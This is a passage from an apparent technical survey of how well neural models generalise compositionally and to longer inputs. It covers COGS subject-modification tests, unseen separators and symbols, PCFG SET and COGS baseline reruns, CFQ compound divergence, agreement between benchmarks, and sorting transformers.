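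They also did the reverse and added training evidence for the subject test, putting phrases with "beside" into some training subjects while keeping phrases with "in" and "on" out. Accuracy rose from 0.04 to 0.87. COGS has only these three prepositions. If each accounts for about a third of the test, a model that had learned only the "beside" phrases would score about 0.33, so the model must have extended the pattern to most of the "in" and "on" phrases.

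Pretrained T5 scored 76% on the ReCOGS version of the subject test. Jabbar and colleagues attribute this to pretraining on ordinary English text, which contains many modified subjects and so rules out the restrictive grammar. But pretrained T5 scored 0% on the original COGS test and 0.8% on SLOG's, so exposure to English was not enough on its own. ReCOGS has simpler formulas, random numbers and training sentences with objects moved to the front, and some of the improvement must come from these changes.

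The experiments with names and "beside" show that these models depend heavily on seeing something similar in the held-out position. Moisio and colleagues reply that the experiments show only that the subject test is harder without such examples, not that it is unfair. In their view, adding "beside" turns it into a test of known structures with new words, and success on that easier test does not show that the original is ill-posed.

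### Adults learning an artificial language

Kim and Smolensky (2024) defend the original design in *Structural Generalization of Modification in Adult Learners of an Artificial Language*. They accept that the data fit more than one grammar, but argue that such a test needs this ambiguity to show which one the learner prefers. If people reliably choose the grammar that allows modified subjects, it is fair to ask the same of a model meant to generalise as people do.

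To find out, they taught English-speaking adults a language of eight invented words. Five words named shapes, two were verbs meaning roughly "hit" and "hop", and one was an adjective that followed its noun. The verb came first, then the subject, then the object. Participants watched short videos of moving shapes and typed descriptions, which were corrected during training. In the 20 training examples, the adjective modified only the object. The test had 14 videos and no corrections. Five videos came from training, five required new sentences of familiar kinds, and four required an adjective on the subject.

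The analysis covers only people who described all five repeated videos correctly. In the first experiment, where the adjective meant "blue", this left 26 of 68 participants. They gave the expected description for 88% of the videos that required a modified subject, and 22 of the 26 did so every time.

English speakers already say "the blue star hit the circle", so participants in the first experiment might have carried over a habit from English. The second experiment therefore used an adjective meaning that a shape cracked as a result of the collision. English allows this kind of modification only for objects, as in "wiped the table clean", so "The man wiped the table exhausted" cannot mean that the wiping exhausted him. Of 112 participants, 55 learned the training examples, and they gave the expected answer for 68% of the new structures. Kim and Smolensky report that 47% of these learners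 always modified the subject when the video called for it, 38% did so at least once but not always, and 13% never did.

Jabbar and colleagues object that adults come to the task with a lifetime of experience with language and an ability to learn quickly from a few examples, and that models trained from scratch have neither. They also doubt that the second experiment blocked the influence of English. A participant who typed the adjective after the subject may have meant "the broken circle hit the triangle", which is ordinary English. The participants' explanations don't settle this, since many said only that the adjective meant "broken" or "break".

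The human task also differs from COGS in ways that probably made it easier. An adjective adds no second noun to the subject, so learners can't match the verb to the wrong noun in that phrase. Kim and Smolensky had tried prepositional phrases in pilot studies, but only 10% of participants learned the training examples. Participants also saw only 20 sentences, so the absence of modified subjects could easily be an accident. The 24,155 examples in COGS give a learner much better grounds for thinking that the language forbids them.

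Still, the second experiment is good evidence that most people who learn such a pattern extend it beyond the position where they learned it. Researchers therefore have a reason to want models to do the same, but the experiment doesn't give them grounds to expect it from a small transformer trained on no other language data.

### Building the preference into the model

Jabbar and colleagues suggest two remedies, pretraining and an explicit bias that treats subjects and objects as the same kind of phrase. Two parsers tested on SLOG have a similar bias. The AM-Parser predicts a type for each word and combines the types by fixed rules. The parser with fixed rules from Wei's second 2026 paper does the same, but its types also specify whether a word combines with material to its left or right. Wei's parser gives a prepositional phrase the same type in subjects and objects, so what it learns about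 the phrase in one position applies in the other.

The table compares the two parsers with the pretrained transformers on several positions missing from SLOG's training data. Both parsers use the pretrained model BERT to read the sentence. Scores are average accuracies in per cent.

| Unseen position | T5 | LLaMA | AM-Parser | Wei's parser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prepositional phrase modifying a subject | 0.8 | 28.9 | 57.6 | 92.8 |
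| Relative clause modifying a subject ("The cat that froze smiled") | 0.2 | 29.5 | 55.8 | 61.9 |
| Relative clause modifying an indirect object | 36.6 | 55.0 | 74.4 | 78.4 |
| Relative clause with its indirect object missing ("the cat that Emma gave a cake to") | 0.0 | 2.5 | 0.0 | 96.9 |
| Question about an indirect object ("Who did Emma give the cake to?") | 0.4 | 73.5 | 41.4 | 71.4 |

Wei credits the left and right types for the improvement over the AM-Parser, but acknowledges that the systems also differ in their training and output components. Wei also chose the types to cover every structure in SLOG, including those found only in the test set, so part of the generalisation came from Wei's design. But relative clauses on subjects remained difficult, and replacing BERT with a stronger pretrained model lowered the score on these clauses to 52.0%.

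Accuracy on questions varied widely between runs, which the averages do not show. The AM-Parser's accuracy on questions about indirect objects ranged from 0 to about 80% depending on the seed. Li and colleagues attribute this variation to the word types that the questions require, which are rare in training.

### When a position split tests a rule

A position split tests a rule if the training data show that the held-out item belongs to some class and that other members of the class can occupy the held-out position. The test with Paula meets this condition, and so does the subject test once "beside" phrases occur in subjects in training. If no member of the class occurs in the held-out position, the training data don't determine whether the class can appear there. A score of 0 then means that the model either generalised by a different rule from the designers' or could not apply theirs, and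 it may still have learned everything the training data determined.

Deciding which phrases belong to the same class is hard. In the COGS training data, simple noun phrases such as "the cake" occur as subjects, but modified ones such as "the cake on the table" do not. A model that groups the two together has seen many examples of that class as subjects. Whether a model can apply a rule in the subject test or must guess therefore depends on how much evidence the data give for that grouping.

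Moisio and colleagues varied this evidence, using a revised formula format and 12 seeds. No training subject contained a prepositional phrase at any stage. With only simple nouns, names and object-modifying prepositional phrases in training, accuracy on modified subjects was 1.7%. Adding participial phrases in both subjects and objects raised it to 16.8%, and then adding adjectives and relative clauses raised it to 55.4%. Plurals and more verb tenses brought a further rise to 73.3%, and two invented kinds of modifier, with their own labels in the formulas, raised it to 92.4%. Adding more sentences of the original kinds had not helped.

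The added participial phrases and relative clauses may also have helped because they can put a noun between the subject and its verb, which gives the model practice at ignoring the nearer noun. But adding participial phrases only to subjects raised accuracy to just 6.2%, so this practice was not enough alone. The larger gain came when the same phrases also appeared in objects, alongside the prepositional phrases, where the model could learn that the two kinds of phrase are interchangeable.

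## Separators and symbols the model has not been trained on

The COGS subject test puts known words in new positions. Other tests keep the rule and change a symbol. Take the model that learned to reverse lists of digits, with a bar between each list and its reverse. Researchers can change its symbols in three ways:

- They can replace the bar with a semicolon at test only, so that the model meets a boundary marker it never saw in that role.
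- They can drop the bar, or add commas between the digits, in training and test alike. No token is then new at test, and any change in accuracy comes from the format itself.
- They can put a new content symbol, such as Q, into the test lists. The model then has to write a token that it never wrote in training.

If the semicolon or Q never occurred in training at all, its embedding is untrained, much like the vector for an unseen position index.

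### Removing symbols from the COGS formulas

Wu and colleagues changed the COGS format throughout by removing symbols that carry no meaning. A variable such as x₃ takes up three tokens, `x`, `_` and `3`, but only the number distinguishes it from other variables. They removed the prefix `x _`, then the brackets, then the commas. These steps shorten the formula for "Liam held the boy beside a table" from 53 tokens to 39, then 29, then 26.

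They trained new models on each format and tested them on two names in new roles. "Paula" is the name from the previous section, and "Lina" occurs in training only as a subject. The table gives average accuracy over 20 seeds, in per cent.

| Removed | Transformer, Lina as object | Transformer, Paula as object | Transformer, Paula as subject | LSTM, Paula as object | LSTM, Paula as subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
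| Nothing | 74.4 | 62.4 | 97.6 | 21.9 | 69.0 |
| Prefix | 91.9 | 81.1 | 99.2 | 18.1 | 76.5 |
| Prefix, brackets | 86.0 | 71.2 | 97.8 | 24.6 | 88.1 |
| Prefix, brackets, commas | 88.3 | 73.4 | 99.0 | 14.7 | 65.4 |

Dropping the prefix helped the transformer a lot with names as objects. Dropping brackets and commas had mixed effects, some of which may be noise. For example, the transformer's 71.2% has a 95% confidence interval of 61.3% to 81.1%. None of the removals significantly improved results on the tests with deeper nesting or modified subjects.

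Wu and colleagues suggest that the prefix skews the frequencies of token pairs. In the training formulas, `x` follows a comma 44,846 times, while `Emma`, the most common name, follows one only 4,279 times. A model that relies on these frequencies will tend to write `x` after a comma even where a name belongs. Without the prefix, the variable's number comes straight after the comma, and because there are many different numbers, no single token follows commas far more often than the others.

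This is plausible but untested. Variables as a group still follow commas as often as before, so the change would help only a model that responds to the frequency of individual tokens. Shorter formulas alone do not explain the gain, because the transformer did worse with names as objects when the formulas were shortened further. Whatever the explanation, the 62.4% on the original format partly reflects how COGS writes its variables, so it underestimates how well the transformer can use "Paula" in a new role.

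### Changing only the separator

No published experiments seem to train a model from scratch with one separator and test it with another, changing nothing else. *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* (2025) comes fairly close. It trained models from scratch to transform four-letter strings, for instance by moving the first letter of APPL to the end, then inserted, deleted or replaced tokens in the test questions. Inserting an unknown token did the most damage, and changes to the letters and operation symbols mattered more than changes to other tokens. But inserting a token among the letters also makes the string longer, and models trained on four letters already failed on strings of three or five without any unknown token.

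Experiments on pretrained language models isolate the separator's effect better. In *A single character can make or break your LLM evals*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave models prompts with several worked examples followed by a question, and changed only the character between the examples, trying 30 characters in all. The table shows accuracy in per cent on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many school and university subjects.

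| Model | Best character | Worst character | Average of all 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 52.0 (line break) | 33.7 (&) | 39.8 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 65.0 (!) | 41.5 (#) | 49.7 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 60.2 (!) | 30.8 (?) | 43.4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 80.2 (!) | 64.2 (closing bracket) | 73.7 |
| GPT-4o | 78.6 (@) | 33.0 (?) | 69.3 |

The gap between the best and worst of 30 separator characters overstates the typical effect. GPT-4o's average is much closer to its best score than to its worst, so most separators lowered its score only slightly. The effect also depends on the task. Qwen's accuracy varied by only 1.8 points on a set of science questions, but the smaller Llama's ranged from 0% to 95% when it had to look up a key among the examples and return its value. In that lookup task, the model's attention score for the right key was 25% higher with line breaks than with spaces.

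All 30 characters appeared in these models' pretraining data, so untrained embeddings cannot explain the differences. Some characters may have appeared less often as boundaries between examples. Consistent with this, accuracy rose when Su and colleagues added a line to the prompt that named the separator. Qwen's average on MMLU rose from 49.7% to 63.9%. But the added line also said that multiple-choice questions with answers would follow, so naming the separator may not account for the whole gain. Fine-tuning a model on data with randomly varied separators did not help, and the researchers suspect this was because the data contained no prompts with several examples.

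A new separator need not do harm if the prompt shows how it works. *Spelling-out is not Straightforward* (2025) had a model spell words letter by letter, and replaced the spaces between letters with slashes in the examples, the question and the expected output. It used small classifiers to test how well each layer of the model encoded the letters, and the results followed a similar pattern with both separators.

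### Separators that change the tokens around them

A language model's tokeniser usually groups common sequences of characters into single tokens, so adding a separator can change how the content next to it is tokenised. *Debugging code world models* (2026) gives an example in which a model has to predict how a program splits the string "a-.-.b" at each "-.". By itself, "-." is a single token, but the tokeniser divides the longer string differently. That token does not occur in the string, so the model cannot find the separator by matching it.

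*Tokenization Constraints in LLMs* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2025) measured this effect by having GPT-4o-mini count the letter *b*, step by step, in random strings of *a*'s and *b*'s. The letters were the same in every format, but in a plain string the tokeniser merges several of them into one token. Accuracy is the percentage of correct counts over 1,000 strings for each length range.

| Format | 10–20 letters | 20–30 letters | 30–40 letters |
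|---|---|---|---|
| Plain string | 47.7 | 9.4 | 2.7 |
| Spaces between letters | 63.7 | 34.0 | 18.6 |
| Commas and spaces | 69.3 | 56.1 | 42.3 |
| Extra delimiters that make each letter a separate token | 96.5 | 90.0 | 70.8 |

At 20 to 30 letters, changing only the format changed accuracy by 80.6 points, the largest gap in the study. The model did better on 30 to 40 separate letters than on 10 to 20 letters in a plain string, even though the separators added to the input's length. A test that used only plain strings would have greatly understated the model's ability to count long sequences.

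Gaps of more than 70 points occurred only in counting. The largest gap in reversing strings was 29.5 points, between 8.6% for plain random strings of 10 to 15 letters and 38.1% for lists. The formats also differed much less in counting when models didn't write out steps. No single format was best for every model. Claude 3.5 Sonnet counted *b*'s in the longest strings with 94.2% accuracy when commas and spaces separated the letters, and 89.8% with the extra delimiters. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the extra delimiters led it to write too much irrelevant text.

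Separators can also do more than keep letters apart. For example, the markers that some researchers place beside digits in addition problems indicate which digits belong together.

### Names the model has never written

A new content symbol is especially hard for a model when it has to output that symbol. *When can transformers reason with abstract symbols?* (2023) analyses the simplest case, in which a model learns to answer A with A, B with B and C with C, and must then answer D with D. The paper proves that, for a simple transformer with very large embeddings, the loss on D does not fall in early training. The model can learn to link each training symbol to itself without learning anything that applies to D.

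Adding one trainable number, *b*, makes copying possible. Each attention head adds *b* times the attended token's embedding to its output. If the model uses the same embeddings for input and output, this makes the attended token more likely to come next, whichever token it is.

If a task asks only for a class, such as whether two symbols match, the model does not have to output new symbols. *When Symbol Names Should Not Matter* (2026) shows that accuracy on new symbols can still depend on which training examples share symbols, even between two training sets that use every symbol equally often.

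Lazić, Fowl and colleagues (2026), in *To See the Unseen*, found a further difficulty when several names are new. They trained transformers with 60 to 75 million parameters to solve logic problems such as "If A then B. Facts: A. Query: B?" by writing out their reasoning before answering yes or no. Each name was a single token from a set of 150, 600, 2,400 or 9,600, and the researchers reserved another 100 tokens for the test. Ordinary transformers solved problems with known names but failed when the query contained a new one. In their reasoning, they ignored the new name or replaced it with a known one, and they mostly erred by answering "no" when the correct answer was "yes".

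The cause lies partly in the output layer, which has one vector for each token. An unused position vector never enters the training computation, but an unused token's output vector does, because the model assigns a probability to every token in the vocabulary. Training pushes the vectors of all unused tokens in nearly the same direction, to make these tokens less likely, while weight decay shrinks them. For two unused tokens *i* and *j*, Lazić and colleagues prove that after one step of gradient descent the distance between their vectors is at most

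(1 − *ηλ* + *ηr*²*p*) ‖*W*ᵢ − *W*ⱼ‖.

As before, *η* is the learning rate and *λ* is the weight decay. The size of the model's final internal state is at most *r*, and *p* is the highest probability the model gives either token on the training data. Once the model has learned that these tokens never occur, *p* becomes tiny, *r*²*p* drops below *λ*, and the vectors move closer together at every step. The models also used these vectors to represent input tokens, so two new names in a problem had almost identical input vectors.

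The researchers tried several repairs. One was copy attention, a set of extra heads that add the embeddings of attended tokens to the final output, much like the number *b* above. The others changed how the token vectors were trained.

| Token vectors | Ordinary transformer | With copy attention |
|---|---|---|
| Trained as usual | Fails with new names | Copes with one new name if trained on 9,600 names, but fails if all names are new |
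| Frozen at their random starting values | Copes with new names | Copes, with higher accuracy or fewer training names |
| Reset every 100 steps | Copes if trained on enough names | Copes with new names |
| Reset every 100 steps, but only for the first 10,000 of 50,000 steps | Fails once the resets stop | Copes, except when trained on only 150 names |

With copy attention, models trained on 600 or 2,400 names also handled one new name early in training but later lost this ability. Testing only at the end of training would not have shown that they ever had it.

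The success with frozen vectors shows that an ordinary transformer can learn to apply the logical rules to new names. It does not prove that the failing models had learned the same procedure, because freezing also stops a model from storing information about particular names in their vectors, which may lead it to learn a more general solution. Similar vectors also do not always cause failure. After the temporary resets, the models with copy attention could still tell the names apart, even though the unused vectors again had a cosine similarity of about 0.9, where 1 means the same direction.

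The same thing happens to some extent in larger models. Google's Gemma 3 models have 99 tokens reserved for later use. In the 1-billion-parameter version, their average cosine similarity was 0.78, compared with 0.09 for ordinary tokens. In the 27-billion version, the figures were 0.24 and 0.01. When Lazić and colleagues fine-tuned the smallest model on logic problems, it took about 5,000 steps to reach 90% accuracy with reserved tokens as names, but about 500 with letters or adjectives.

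Building new names from known tokens avoids untrained vectors, but models can still fail when the names are longer than those in training. In another experiment, Lazić and colleagues trained models on names of up to two, three, four or five letters, with one token per letter. The models handled new names of the trained lengths well, but accuracy fell when names were one letter longer. Models trained on names of up to two or three letters tended to cut longer names to that length, and the others sometimes did too. On a problem with longer names, such a model could follow the logic correctly and still mix up the names.

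### Rare words in new roles

A model can make errors with a symbol even after it has learned to write it. In *Uncontrolled Lexical Exposure Leads to Overestimation of Compositional Generalization in Pretrained Models*, Kim, Linzen and Smolensky (2022) tested T5 on COGS after replacing the words that COGS restricts to one role in training, such as "hedgehog". T5 had probably seen "hedgehog" in every role during pretraining, so the original test did not really hold anything out. The replacements were either invented words, such as "bahufowu", which T5 reads as several known tokens, or completely new tokens. Accuracy on the full set of generalisation tests fell from 83% to 64–69% with invented words and to 6–32% with new tokens.

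As a control, they also tested the renamed words in new sentences, keeping the words in their familiar role. The table compares the results, in per cent, with those from tests that put known words into new roles or constructions.

| Replacement | Familiar role | New role or construction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97.3 | 96.3 |
| Invented words, four kinds | 69.9–78.3 | 74.0–79.8 |
| New tokens with random vectors | 79.3 | 36.8 |

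With invented words, T5 did no worse in new roles than in familiar ones, so its lower scores came from difficulty with the words. With new tokens, it did much worse in new roles. The model could write these tokens, since about 97% of its outputs on these tests contained at least one.

Pretraining contributed to the problem. A smaller T5 trained only on COGS scored 87.4% on new tokens in new roles, while the fully pretrained version scored 32.6%. *The Validity of Evaluation Results* (2023) likewise found that renaming words hurt pretrained models but not models trained from scratch. A model trained from scratch learns all its token vectors together, whereas a pretrained model has to fit the new vectors into a network trained without them.

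### What a drop can be blamed on

Suppose the list-reversing model fails completely when a semicolon replaces the bar. It may have learned a correct way to reverse lists that starts only when it reads a bar. If every training example used a bar, nothing in the data showed that another token could serve as the separator. The failure shows that the model depends on the bar, but not whether it can reverse lists.

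A better test would train the model on the task with several other separators and include the semicolon only in training data for a different task. The semicolon's vector would then be trained, and the data would show that separators are interchangeable. If the model still failed with the semicolon, we could reasonably say that it had not learned what separators have in common.

Researchers who test a model on new content symbols need to find out whether it has trouble reading them or writing them. *Do Transformers know symbolic rules, and would we know if they did?* (2022) proposes training a model on a rule with one set of ten symbols and testing it with another. Some tasks require the model to copy or reverse a sequence, while others only ask whether it is a palindrome or contains a repeated symbol. A model that can spot repeats among the new symbols but cannot copy them can evidently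 tell them apart, so its trouble is probably in writing them. Researchers can also mix a few symbols from the second set into training, as a hint that the rule applies to both. If the model can read and write the new symbols in other tasks but fails on the task being tested, the procedure it learned is most likely tied to the training symbols.

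## PCFG SET and rerun baselines: how training choices change the verdict

Most of the controls so far changed the data or the scoring. Researchers have also kept a benchmark unchanged and varied only the model's design and training. Scores sometimes rose enough to overturn the original conclusion, as happened with COGS and with PCFG SET, the benchmark Hupkes and colleagues built to study compositionality.

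An input in PCFG SET is an instruction for editing strings of symbols. Six operations take one string. For example, `repeat` writes it twice, `swap` exchanges its first and last symbols, and `echo` writes its last symbol again. Four operations take two strings with a comma between them, such as `append`, which joins them, and `remove_first`, which discards the first. Operations can apply to the results of other operations, as in this input:

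`append swap F G H , repeat I J`

Here `swap` turns F G H into H G F, `repeat` turns I J into I J I J, and `append` joins the results. The model has to write H G F I J I J directly, without first writing the intermediate strings.

The benchmark has about 100,000 examples, with lengths and nesting depths that match those of English sentences. On test examples from the same distribution as the training data, an LSTM scored 79%, a convolutional network 85% and a transformer 92%, averaged over three runs.

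### Length and the number of operations

For their productivity split, Hupkes and colleagues trained on inputs with up to eight operations and tested on inputs with nine to 35. Input lengths overlapped, with 3 to 53 tokens in training and 14 to 71 at test, so this isn't strictly a length split. The longest output had 200 tokens in training and 736 at test. Accuracy fell to 30% for the LSTM, 31% for the convolutional network and 50% for the transformer.

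Inputs with many operations might be harder even for models trained on them, so Hupkes and colleagues compared the models trained on the productivity split with models trained on the ordinary split, which included some of these inputs in its training data. Both groups had about the same number of training examples. The productivity-split models did worse at almost every input length, nesting depth and number of operations, and the researchers concluded that they struggle to extrapolate.

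The comparison at equal length is hard to interpret, though, because a 20-token input in the productivity test has at least nine operations, while ordinary inputs of about that length average around five. The comparison at equal numbers of operations is cleaner. In that comparison, only the transformer did clearly worse when its training had not included so many operations. The LSTM and the convolutional network scored about the same either way.

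A further experiment applied a single operation to increasingly long strings. Strings in the training inputs had at most five symbols. The LSTM's accuracy dropped to zero at six symbols and the transformer's beyond nine, while the convolutional network still got a few strings of 12 or 13 symbols right. In a typical error, a model failed on `reverse A B C D E E` but could work out `reverse echo A B C D E`. Both have the correct output E E D C B A, so output length can't explain the error. Extra symbols also did no harm when they were in a string that the model only had to discard.

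Hupkes and colleagues suggest that the models learned to apply whole combinations of operations at once to strings of familiar lengths. A model that does this can score well on in-distribution tests without having learned a general version of `reverse`.

Stopping too early explains only some of the errors. The wrong output was a fragment of the correct one in 22% of the LSTM's errors, 6% of the convolutional network's and 8% of the transformer's. These figures are lower bounds, because they exclude outputs that stopped early and also contained another mistake.

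### Rerunning the baselines

Hupkes and colleagues took their training settings from earlier work and warned against drawing general conclusions about the three architectures from the scores. Csordás and colleagues later reran the transformers on PCFG SET and COGS with different settings.

| Benchmark | Transformer and training | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| PCFG SET, productivity split | Original, 25 passes through the data | 50% |
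| | About 237 passes | 65% |
| | Same weights in every layer | 78% |
| | Same weights in every layer, relative position encoding | 85% |
| COGS, all generalisation tests | Original | 35% |
| | Original code without early stopping | 65% |
| | New embedding scaling and other training settings | 80% |
| | Relative position encoding as well | 81% |

Csordás and colleagues credit longer training alone for the rise from 50% to 65% on PCFG SET, but their 65% model also scaled its embeddings differently. With the original scaling, longer training gave 47% on average, with a standard deviation of 27 points.

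Most of the improvement on COGS must have come from the 18 tests that put known words into known structures, because the three structural tests make up only a seventh of the total and the improved transformers still scored 0% on nested clauses. The new settings therefore changed the conclusion about COGS as a whole, but not about nested clauses.

### When to stop training

Early stopping means ending training once the model's performance on a validation set, a set of examples kept out of training, has not improved for several regular checks in a row. This saves computing time and is meant to prevent overfitting, in which a model keeps improving on its training examples while getting worse on new ones.

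The transformers soon reached almost 100% accuracy on the COGS validation set, which was in-distribution, but their accuracy on the generalisation tests kept rising after that. In some runs, early stopping would have picked a model with less than half the generalisation accuracy of the final model.

Even with a validation set of unfamiliar examples, the choice of measure matters. Many researchers track the loss, which depends on the probability the model assigns to the correct output. In some of the runs by Csordás and colleagues, loss and accuracy on the generalisation tests rose together. For example, if the probability of the correct output rises from 0.3 to 0.95 for one example and falls from 0.01 to 0.00001 for another, the model now gets the first example right, but the average loss doubles from 2.9 to 5.8 because the loss for a confident mistake has no upper limit.

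Longer training isn't always better, however. Vasylenko, Lindemann and colleagues (2026), in *Length Generalization Needs Proper Regularization*, trained language models with 400 million parameters on passages of about 2,000 tokens and tested them on passages of 4,000 to 8,000. With weight decay, accuracy on the longer passages peaked after 12,000 to 28,000 training steps and then declined. Without it, accuracy peaked at 44,000 steps and the peak was 55% higher, but by the end of training accuracy had fallen to almost half of that peak. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, greatly reduced the decline. A large fixed number of training steps, which would have helped on COGS, would therefore have hurt accuracy here.

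### Embedding scaling and other defaults

The original transformer starts with small word vectors and multiplies them by √*d*, where *d* is the number of entries in each vector, before adding the absolute position vectors. Csordás and colleagues compared this with no scaling and with a version that also starts with small word vectors but divides the position vectors by √*d* instead.

| Scaling | COGS, in distribution | COGS, generalisation | PCFG SET, in distribution | PCFG SET, productivity |
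|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word vectors scaled up | 100% | 78% | 92% | 47% |
| None | 100% | 62% | 97% | 63% |
| Position vectors scaled down | 100% | 80% | 96% | 65% |

Going by their formulas, the last two versions differ only in the overall size of their vectors at the start of training. The version that scales down the positions starts with the unscaled version's vectors divided by √*d*, so the balance between word and position is the same. This factor has nothing to do with interpreting English sentences, but it changed the COGS generalisation score by 18 points. Both versions had 100% in-distribution accuracy on COGS, so that measure could not have been used to choose between them.

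In *Making Transformers Solve Compositional Tasks*, Ontañón, Ainslie and colleagues (2021) independently tested many small transformers, which scored between 4% and 63% on the productivity split. The scores depended on the position encoding, the model's size, whether layers shared weights and whether the model had a component for copying input tokens. Sharing weights raised the largest model's score from 53% to 63% but lowered most models' scores on COGS. When the researchers rebuilt the model in another software library, they could not reproduce some results until they matched the original version's default starting values and the placement of a normalisation step.

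They also changed the output format of COGS from a formula to labels on each input word, and a fixed program built the formula from those labels. The number of labels always matches the length of the sentence, so the model can't stop too early. The best version scored 68% on nested phrases and 23% on nested clauses, where their formula-writing models had scored close to zero.

### Validating on intermediate lengths

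Csordás and colleagues propose giving each generalisation split its own validation set and a test set harder than the validation set. On PCFG SET, researchers could train on up to eight operations, choose settings on nine to eleven, and test on twelve or more. Settings that suit only the validation range would lose accuracy on the test.

Without such a set, researchers can only look at the test set. Csordás and colleagues did this to study early stopping, and for absolute encodings they reported whichever scaling had the best test score. Choosing by test score favours lucky results. If scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 27 points, as they did with the original scaling on PCFG SET, the best of five runs will average about 30 points above the mean.

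Keysers, Schärli and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring Compositional Generalization*, argue for choosing settings on in-distribution data alone. If the validation set resembles the test set, they say, the experiment measures whether an architecture can be made to generalise in one known way. Using only in-distribution data measures how a model copes with a change it wasn't prepared for. Both are reasonable to measure, but the results can be very different. The original COGS score of 35% measures how the model copes without preparation, while the 81% is closer to a measure of whether the architecture can be made to generalise.

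Recent studies still mostly avoid selecting models by their scores on longer inputs. *Attending to Memory Writes Reduces Seed Variability in Recurrent Length Generalization* (2026) reports results for the model after 40,000 updates and, as a check, for the version with the lowest loss on validation sequences of the training length. Yang and colleagues trained their arithmetic models until in-range accuracy levelled off at 99% or more. This avoids tuning on the test set but, as COGS showed, may end training while accuracy on harder inputs is still improving.

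### Measuring new combinations

Keysers and colleagues wanted to measure how unfamiliar a test set is in a more general way than by the length of its examples. They built CFQ, a set of 239,357 questions, mostly about films, that a model must translate into database queries. They call the rules that generate an example its atoms and the combinations of these rules its compounds. In a simple case, the test questions combine the atoms from training into new compounds. For example, a model trains on "Who directed Inception?" and "Did Christopher Nolan produce Goldfinger?" and is tested on "Who produced Inception?" and "Did Christopher Nolan direct Goldfinger?".

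If *p*ₖ is the share of compound *k* among the compounds in the training set, and *q*ₖ its share in the test set, the compound divergence is

*D* = 1 − Σₖ *p*ₖ^0.1 *q*ₖ^0.9.

It is 0 when the shares are identical and 1 when the sets have no compound in common. Because the exponent on *p*ₖ is small, whether a compound occurs in training matters more than how often it occurs. A compound with a share of 0.1 in both sets adds 0.1 to the sum. If its training share drops to 0.01, it still adds 0.079, but if it never occurs in training, it adds nothing. For atoms, both exponents are 0.5, which makes the measure more sensitive to differences in frequency.

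Keysers and colleagues then searched for splits with as much compound divergence as possible and an atom divergence of no more than 0.02. On CFQ, these maximum-divergence splits had a compound divergence of about 0.70, compared with 0.18 for a length split. An LSTM and two kinds of transformer scored more than 95% on a random split but averaged less than 20% on the maximum-divergence splits.

Across splits, compound divergence accounted for 81–88% of the variation in accuracy, and the ratio of training to test lengths for 11–22%. The comparison somewhat favours divergence, because the researchers built most of the splits to cover the full range of divergence but did not control length. Accuracy on the length split was lower than its divergence would predict, so length also mattered.

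In reruns by Csordás and colleagues, the same changes improved scores much more on the length split than on the maximum-divergence splits. A transformer with shared weights and relative encoding scored 81% on the length split, compared with about 66% in the original study, while the average on the maximum-divergence splits rose only from 19% to 20%.

Compound divergence may not explain difficulty in general. Moisio and colleagues generated more than a hundred variants of SCAN and found that training on more kinds of construction improves generalisation, which they say contradicts the earlier finding.

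### Do the benchmarks agree?

If different splits measure the same ability, they should rank models in a similar order. Sun, Williams and Hupkes tested this in *The Validity of Evaluation Results*, using 18 splits of four datasets. The datasets were SCAN, COGS, and two sets of database questions written by people, GeoQuery and Spider. They compared six modelling approaches: two LSTMs, a transformer, the pretrained models T5 and BART, and a system built around a parser.

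They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, the share of model pairs ranked in the same order on two splits minus the share ranked in opposite orders. It is 1 for identical rankings and averages 0 for unrelated ones. Across all pairs of splits, τ averaged 0.22, which means two splits agreed on about 61% of model pairs, compared with 50% by chance. When they retrained the models with new seeds on the same split, τ averaged 0.76. Only 10 of the 153 pairs of splits had a τ above 0.7.

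Length splits agreed even less:

| Length splits compared | Kendall's τ |
|---|---|
| COGS and GeoQuery | 0.54 |
| COGS and Spider | 0.26 |
| GeoQuery and Spider | 0.23 |
| COGS and SCAN | 0.01 |
| SCAN and Spider | 0.01 |
| GeoQuery and SCAN | −0.09 |

With only six models, single τ values are unreliable, because τ between unrelated rankings would have a standard deviation of about 0.35. The average of 0.16 is stronger evidence that holding out length does not by itself make two benchmarks measure the same thing. Across all kinds of split, the dataset mattered slightly more than the kind of split. The average τ was 0.38 between different splits of the same dataset and 0.32 between the same kind of split on different datasets.

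Which split is harder also depends on the dataset. On CFQ, models did far better on the length split than on the maximum-divergence splits. For GeoQuery, Sun and colleagues used a version of the maximum-divergence method that *Compositional Generalization and Natural Language Variation* (2020) developed for questions written by people. The six approaches averaged 41.7% on the resulting split and 25.8% on the length split.

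Transformers and LSTMs rank differently on different length splits. On SCAN's length split, the transformer scored 0.0% and the two LSTMs scored 15.3% and 11.8%. On GeoQuery's, the transformer scored 22.0% and the LSTMs 18.5% and 16.2%. The order on SCAN also depends on the training recipe, since Csordás and colleagues' transformer with relative positional encoding scored 20% on the same cutoff, more than either LSTM. A score on one length split therefore depends on the training recipe and the dataset as well as the model, so it can't settle which architecture generalises better to longer sequences.

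## Sorting: two learned procedures with the same training accuracy

Models can learn different procedures even when they share an architecture, training recipe and training data. Gatmiry, Henry and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes*, trained small transformers to sort numbers and changed only the random starting weights between runs. Every model sorted lists of the training length perfectly. Some also sorted much longer lists, while others made more and more mistakes as the lists grew.

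Each input is a list of distinct whole numbers in random order, followed by a separator. The model writes the numbers from smallest to largest. In the main experiment, training lists had 16 numbers between 1 and 256, each a single token. The transformers had two layers with one attention head each, and no position encoding, so longer lists could not introduce untrained position vectors. At each step, the model only has to find the smallest number in the list that is larger than the one it has just written. One attention layer can do this, so the task does not require the second.

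### Removing the second attention layer

To find out which models used the spare layer, Gatmiry and colleagues removed the second attention layer from each trained model and retested it at the training length. Nearly all the models then sorted either every list or almost none. Without the first attention layer, no model could sort. The researchers call models that work without the second layer single-stage, and models that need it two-stage. Only the two-stage models stayed almost perfect on longer lists.

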